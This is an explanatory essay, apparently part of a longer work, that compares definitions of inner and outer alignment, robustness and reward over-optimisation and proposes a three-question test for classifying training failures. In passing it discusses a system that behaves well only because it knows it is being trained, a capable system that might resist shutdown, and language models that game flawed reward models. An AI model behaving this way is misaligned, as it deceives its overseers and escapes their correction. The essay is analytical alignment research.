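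Ngo preferred to divide bad behaviour into three kinds of problem. It is an outer problem if it would have scored highly on the training reward or a natural extension of it. It is an inner problem if the system contains a search with its own objective and deliberately chose the behaviour to further that objective. Otherwise it is a robustness problem, meaning that the system doesn't cope with new conditions. A car that skids on ice has a robustness problem under this division, whereas the fault would lie in the outer objective under Wentworth's original definition.

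Wentworth accepted that robustness could be a separate condition and updated his post. In the revised version, a system is aligned if the objective is right, behaviour generalises without error, and training fully optimises the objective. Each condition can fail separately in the cases discussed here. Clipping can make the objective wrong, behaviour learned on dry roads can fail to generalise to ice, and an ε-greedy learner can go a very long time without fully optimising the objective.

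### Outer alignment with unlimited data

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper that introduced the terms inner and outer alignment, replied that outer alignment should concern only the objective, not the whole training process. His *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would not lead to actions that people judge harmful.

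The two definitions give opposite labels to a system that behaves well in training only because it knows it is being trained. Wentworth reasons that if such a system earns the highest possible training reward, the objective has rewarded a harmful system, so this is an outer alignment failure. Hubinger reasons that the system must eventually misbehave on some input. It would therefore not be optimal given infinite data, which for him includes inputs from real use, so the failure can't be outer.

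Wentworth objected that infinite data need not come from the right distribution. A model could misbehave on an input that is rare in training but common in use, and still score well in training. For example, suppose B always fails on certain inputs that it can't tell apart from ordinary ones. If these inputs make up 0.5% of training and 10% of use, B's mean is 1.5 in training and −8 in use. Unlimited data from a mixture of the two would include every kind of input, but the learner would still wrongly choose B over A as long as less than about 5% of the mixture came from real use.

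Another example in the thread is a system that predicts cancer from medical scans. With enough data, identical scans would appear with different diagnoses, because a scan doesn't contain all the relevant information. The system would have to predict the more common diagnosis, and it could be wrong more often in a hospital with different patients.

For reinforcement learning, Hubinger answered that the policy must be optimal in the environment it actually operates in, including after deployment. This removes the problem of the mixture, and he agreed that his definition excludes generalisation error. Critics in the thread objected that a useful definition should separate generalisation error from other errors instead of assuming a situation without it.

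Readers of Hubinger's post also pointed out that a model meets only finitely many inputs, so it could answer all of them optimally by memorisation, without having anything that people would call good intentions. For example, a network that always presses the left button behaves optimally on every input it meets if nobody ever swaps the buttons.

Hubinger's definition is still useful for judging the reward. With unlimited data from real use, designers would know B's failure rate exactly. If B tied with A and they still found B unacceptable, the objective would have to be at fault. But designers can't use the definition to work out what has gone wrong with a car on ice.

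### Robust abilities and robust goals

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) separates two ways a system can fail in new conditions. Its abilities may break down so that it achieves little, as when a delivery van skids on ice. Or its abilities may carry over while its goal does not, so that it competently does something its designers didn't want. For example, a van that learned to reach the depot by following a particular lorry may follow that lorry to another town.

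Mikulik considers competent pursuit of the wrong goal more dangerous in general than incompetent behavior, because a capable enough system might resist being shut down. More robust abilities are therefore not always an improvement. If the goal is wrong, designers may prefer a system that becomes confused in new conditions.

Hubinger makes the same distinction in his definitions. A system is aligned in his sense if it is intent aligned and its abilities hold up in new conditions. It is intent aligned if the objective is good and the learned goal stays faithful to it. Inner alignment is one way to keep the learned goal faithful, and it applies only to systems that search for good plans or actions.

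Ability and goals are both hard to measure. A commenter on Mikulik's post suggested inferring a goal from the system's behaviour in new conditions, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to pursue that goal equally well. For the network that presses left after the buttons have been swapped, this method would probably yield the goal "press left" and a rating of fully competent. But the behaviour also fits the description that the network was supposed to collect points reliably and lacked the ability to notice the change.

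Some researchers avoid this difficulty by treating alignment entirely as a question of how behaviour generalises. One commenter on Wentworth's post proposed that outer alignment should mean that the reward encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment that the learned policy behaves well in deployment. Under these definitions, the ultimate goal is good behaviour in deployment, and a good training reward is only a means to it.

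This view relies on behaviour, which people can observe, while a network's goals are hard to identify and may not exist in any clear form. However, it helps little when nothing changes between training and use. If B fails one time in a hundred in both, its behaviour has generalised perfectly but is still just as dangerous. The view also puts the skidding van and the van that follows the lorry in the same category, although they need different fixes.

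Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies a failure as outer if its main cause is incorrect rewards in training, and as inner if its main cause is inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method that determine how a policy generalises from its training. Classifying by cause avoids having to decide what reward the system would have received in a situation that never came up. But when an ε-greedy learner avoids B, the rewards are correct and no new situation is involved. Classifying by cause therefore allows a further category for effects that come from the selection rule.

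### Fitting a sample and chasing a proxy

More data can also fail to help because the learner is over-optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, rather than overfitting a sample. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that performance on the real aim typically improves for a while, then gets worse as the proxy keeps rising. His examples include language models that write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and models that repeat rare words because a flaw in the reward model gives those words high scores.

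Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in an artificial setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data used to train a second, imperfect reward model. They then optimised answers to score well on the second model and tracked the first model's scores. Both reinforcement learning and picking the best of several answers could lower the first model's score if taken too far, but the relationship between the amount of optimisation and that score had a different mathematical form for each method.

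Overfitting can lead to over-optimisation. Suppose designers train a reward model on 30 recorded attempts with B. There is a 74% chance that none of them contains a failure, and the reward model may then overfit by learning that B always earns 2. If it does, a policy trained on its scores will learn to choose B. More recorded attempts with true scores would help, but a million more attempts scored by the same model would not, because each would get a score of 2.

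Lambert describes a similar experiment, in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Since both halves recorded the same kind of preference, the gap between the reward models came at least partly from which preferences each was trained on, but for the language model it was an error in the objective.

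### Three questions to ask of each case

These distinctions suggest a test:

- **Data:** would unlimited data from the same distribution remove the effect?
- **Reward:** would a correct reward remove it?
- **Carry-over:** does a preference persist in new situations?

If more data removes the effect, the effect is overfitting. If correcting the reward removes it, the reward was misspecified, which is an outer alignment problem. If an unwanted preference carries over to new conditions, the system has learned the wrong goal. If none of these applies, the cause is either the selection rule or, when the failure appears only in new conditions, a lack of ability.

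| Case | Would more data remove it? | Would a correct reward remove it? | Does a preference carry over? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss missing from a small sample | Yes | No | No | Overfitting |
| Shared risk in evolution | No | No | Not necessarily | Selection rule |
| ε-greedy avoidance | No, if the learner picks its own trials | No | No | Selection rule |
| Clipped reward | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Misspecified reward |
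| Reward divided by the group's spread | Only if the groups get much larger | No | Not necessarily | Selection rule |
| Learned attitude to risk | No | Not reliably | Yes | Alignment problem if unwanted |
| Failure only outside training | No | No | Depends on the failure | Lack of ability or wrong goal |

**A rare loss missing from a small sample** is the clearest case of overfitting, because the reward for failure is correct but the learner's data contains no failures. More trials would correct its overestimate of B, though it might still choose B because the two policies really are tied.

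The penalty for **shared risk in evolution** gets stronger over more generations, so sampling error isn't the cause. A designer who imitates this process can remove the penalty by making the number of copies proportional to e^(cR), where R is the return and c is a small constant. The logarithm of growth is then cR, and its long-run average is c for both policies. This changes how returns turn into copies but not the returns, which supports the view that the selection rule causes the penalty. The answer is less clear in nature, because nobody stated an objective. If the objective were long-run growth, the geometric mean would be the right measure, and there would be no gap between the objective and what selection favors.

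Whether **avoidance by an ε-greedy learner** counts as overfitting depends on what "unlimited data" means. Equal numbers of trials for both buttons would remove the preference, but a longer run under the same rule would not. Since the rule determines which data the learner collects, it is more accurate to attribute the preference to the rule than to the sample. A learner given two new buttons starts with no preference between them, but the same rule will probably lead it to avoid the variable one again. Someone who saw only its choices might mistake this for risk aversion. A designer could check by giving the learner the exact averages and turning off updates, in which case its estimates would not favor A.

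**Clipping** is a reward problem, because using the full loss of 98 restores the tie. **Dividing by the group's spread** is harder to classify. The recorded returns are correct and the distortion comes from how the update uses them, but someone who regards the divided score as the real reward could call it misspecification. Testing whether more data helps doesn't settle the question either, because more data reduces the bias only if it makes the groups larger.

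**A learned attitude to risk** would be an alignment problem in the ordinary sense if designers had asked for the highest average reward and got a system that turned down good gambles in new settings. More attempts at the same task wouldn't reveal the attitude, because a fixed habit and a real aversion to variance can produce identical records. A correct reward might not remove it, because both already earn the maximum. But if designers wanted the caution, as in the Forethought proposal, the same attitude would be a success. Some cases are partial, such as a model that is cautious in most large gambles and reckless in the rest.

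**Failures that occur only outside training** have to be examined case by case. When experimenters moved the coin, the CoinRun agent still ran to the right, so it had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. A car that skids on ice lacks the skill to drive on it. It can also be unclear where the training distribution ends. If one road in a million in that distribution was icy, unlimited data would include plenty of ice and the skid would count as overfitting, but it would not if no road was icy. After a few thousand trials on dry roads, a tester might be unable to tell which was the case.

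### Where the five premises hold

The test also helps show where the original argument works. Premise 1, that A and B have equal average reward, can fail if gradient descent repairs B's failures or if conditions change after release. Premise 2, that selection acts on actual results, holds in every case, but this selection doesn't always favor one policy over the other consistently.

The disagreement is mostly about premises 3 and 4.

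| Setting | Do rare losses count against B enough to remove it (premise 3)? | Is the result more cautious than average return requires (premise 4)? |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample of fixed size | Usually not | Usually not |
| Evolution with shared risk | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution with independent risks and a large population | No | No |
| ε-greedy learning | Yes, in the long run | Yes, in behaviour |
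| Plain policy gradient | Not on average | No consistent effect |
| Loosely clipped reward, or division by the group's spread | No, B gains | No, it is less cautious |

The argument therefore works best for populations that share their risks and for learners that choose their own trials. It works badly for the usual ways of training neural networks on reward, some of which favour the risky policy.

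Premise 5, that the gap is an alignment problem, requires in every setting that the designers lose something they wanted, such as average return or the rare discoveries of B's mirror image. Under the 2019 definition, an inner alignment problem also requires the surviving policy to have an objective of its own, and premises 1 to 4 don't show that it has one.

### Whether the label matters

Classifying a case correctly matters because each kind of problem needs a different fix. Overfitting calls for more trials or a fresh test set. A misspecified reward has to be corrected. A faulty selection rule needs to be replaced, for example with one that gives neglected options a bonus or copies candidates in proportion to their scores. An unwanted preference calls for tests and further training on varied tasks, and a lack of ability calls for practice in the missing conditions or a safe fallback.

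Misdiagnosing the problem can waste effort or make it worse. An engineer who mistakes ε-greedy avoidance for a shortage of data may run the learner for longer, which strengthens the preference if exploration shrinks over time. With clipped rewards, another million attempts will contain about 10,000 failures by B, and training will record each as −10. With GRPO, raising the penalty for failure would hardly help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. If a network has already learned to avoid risk, replacing the selection rule after training will not change its behavior.

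The objection is right about some borderline cases. For example, an engineer who will remove the division by the group's spread either way doesn't need to know whether it belongs to the reward or to the selection rule.
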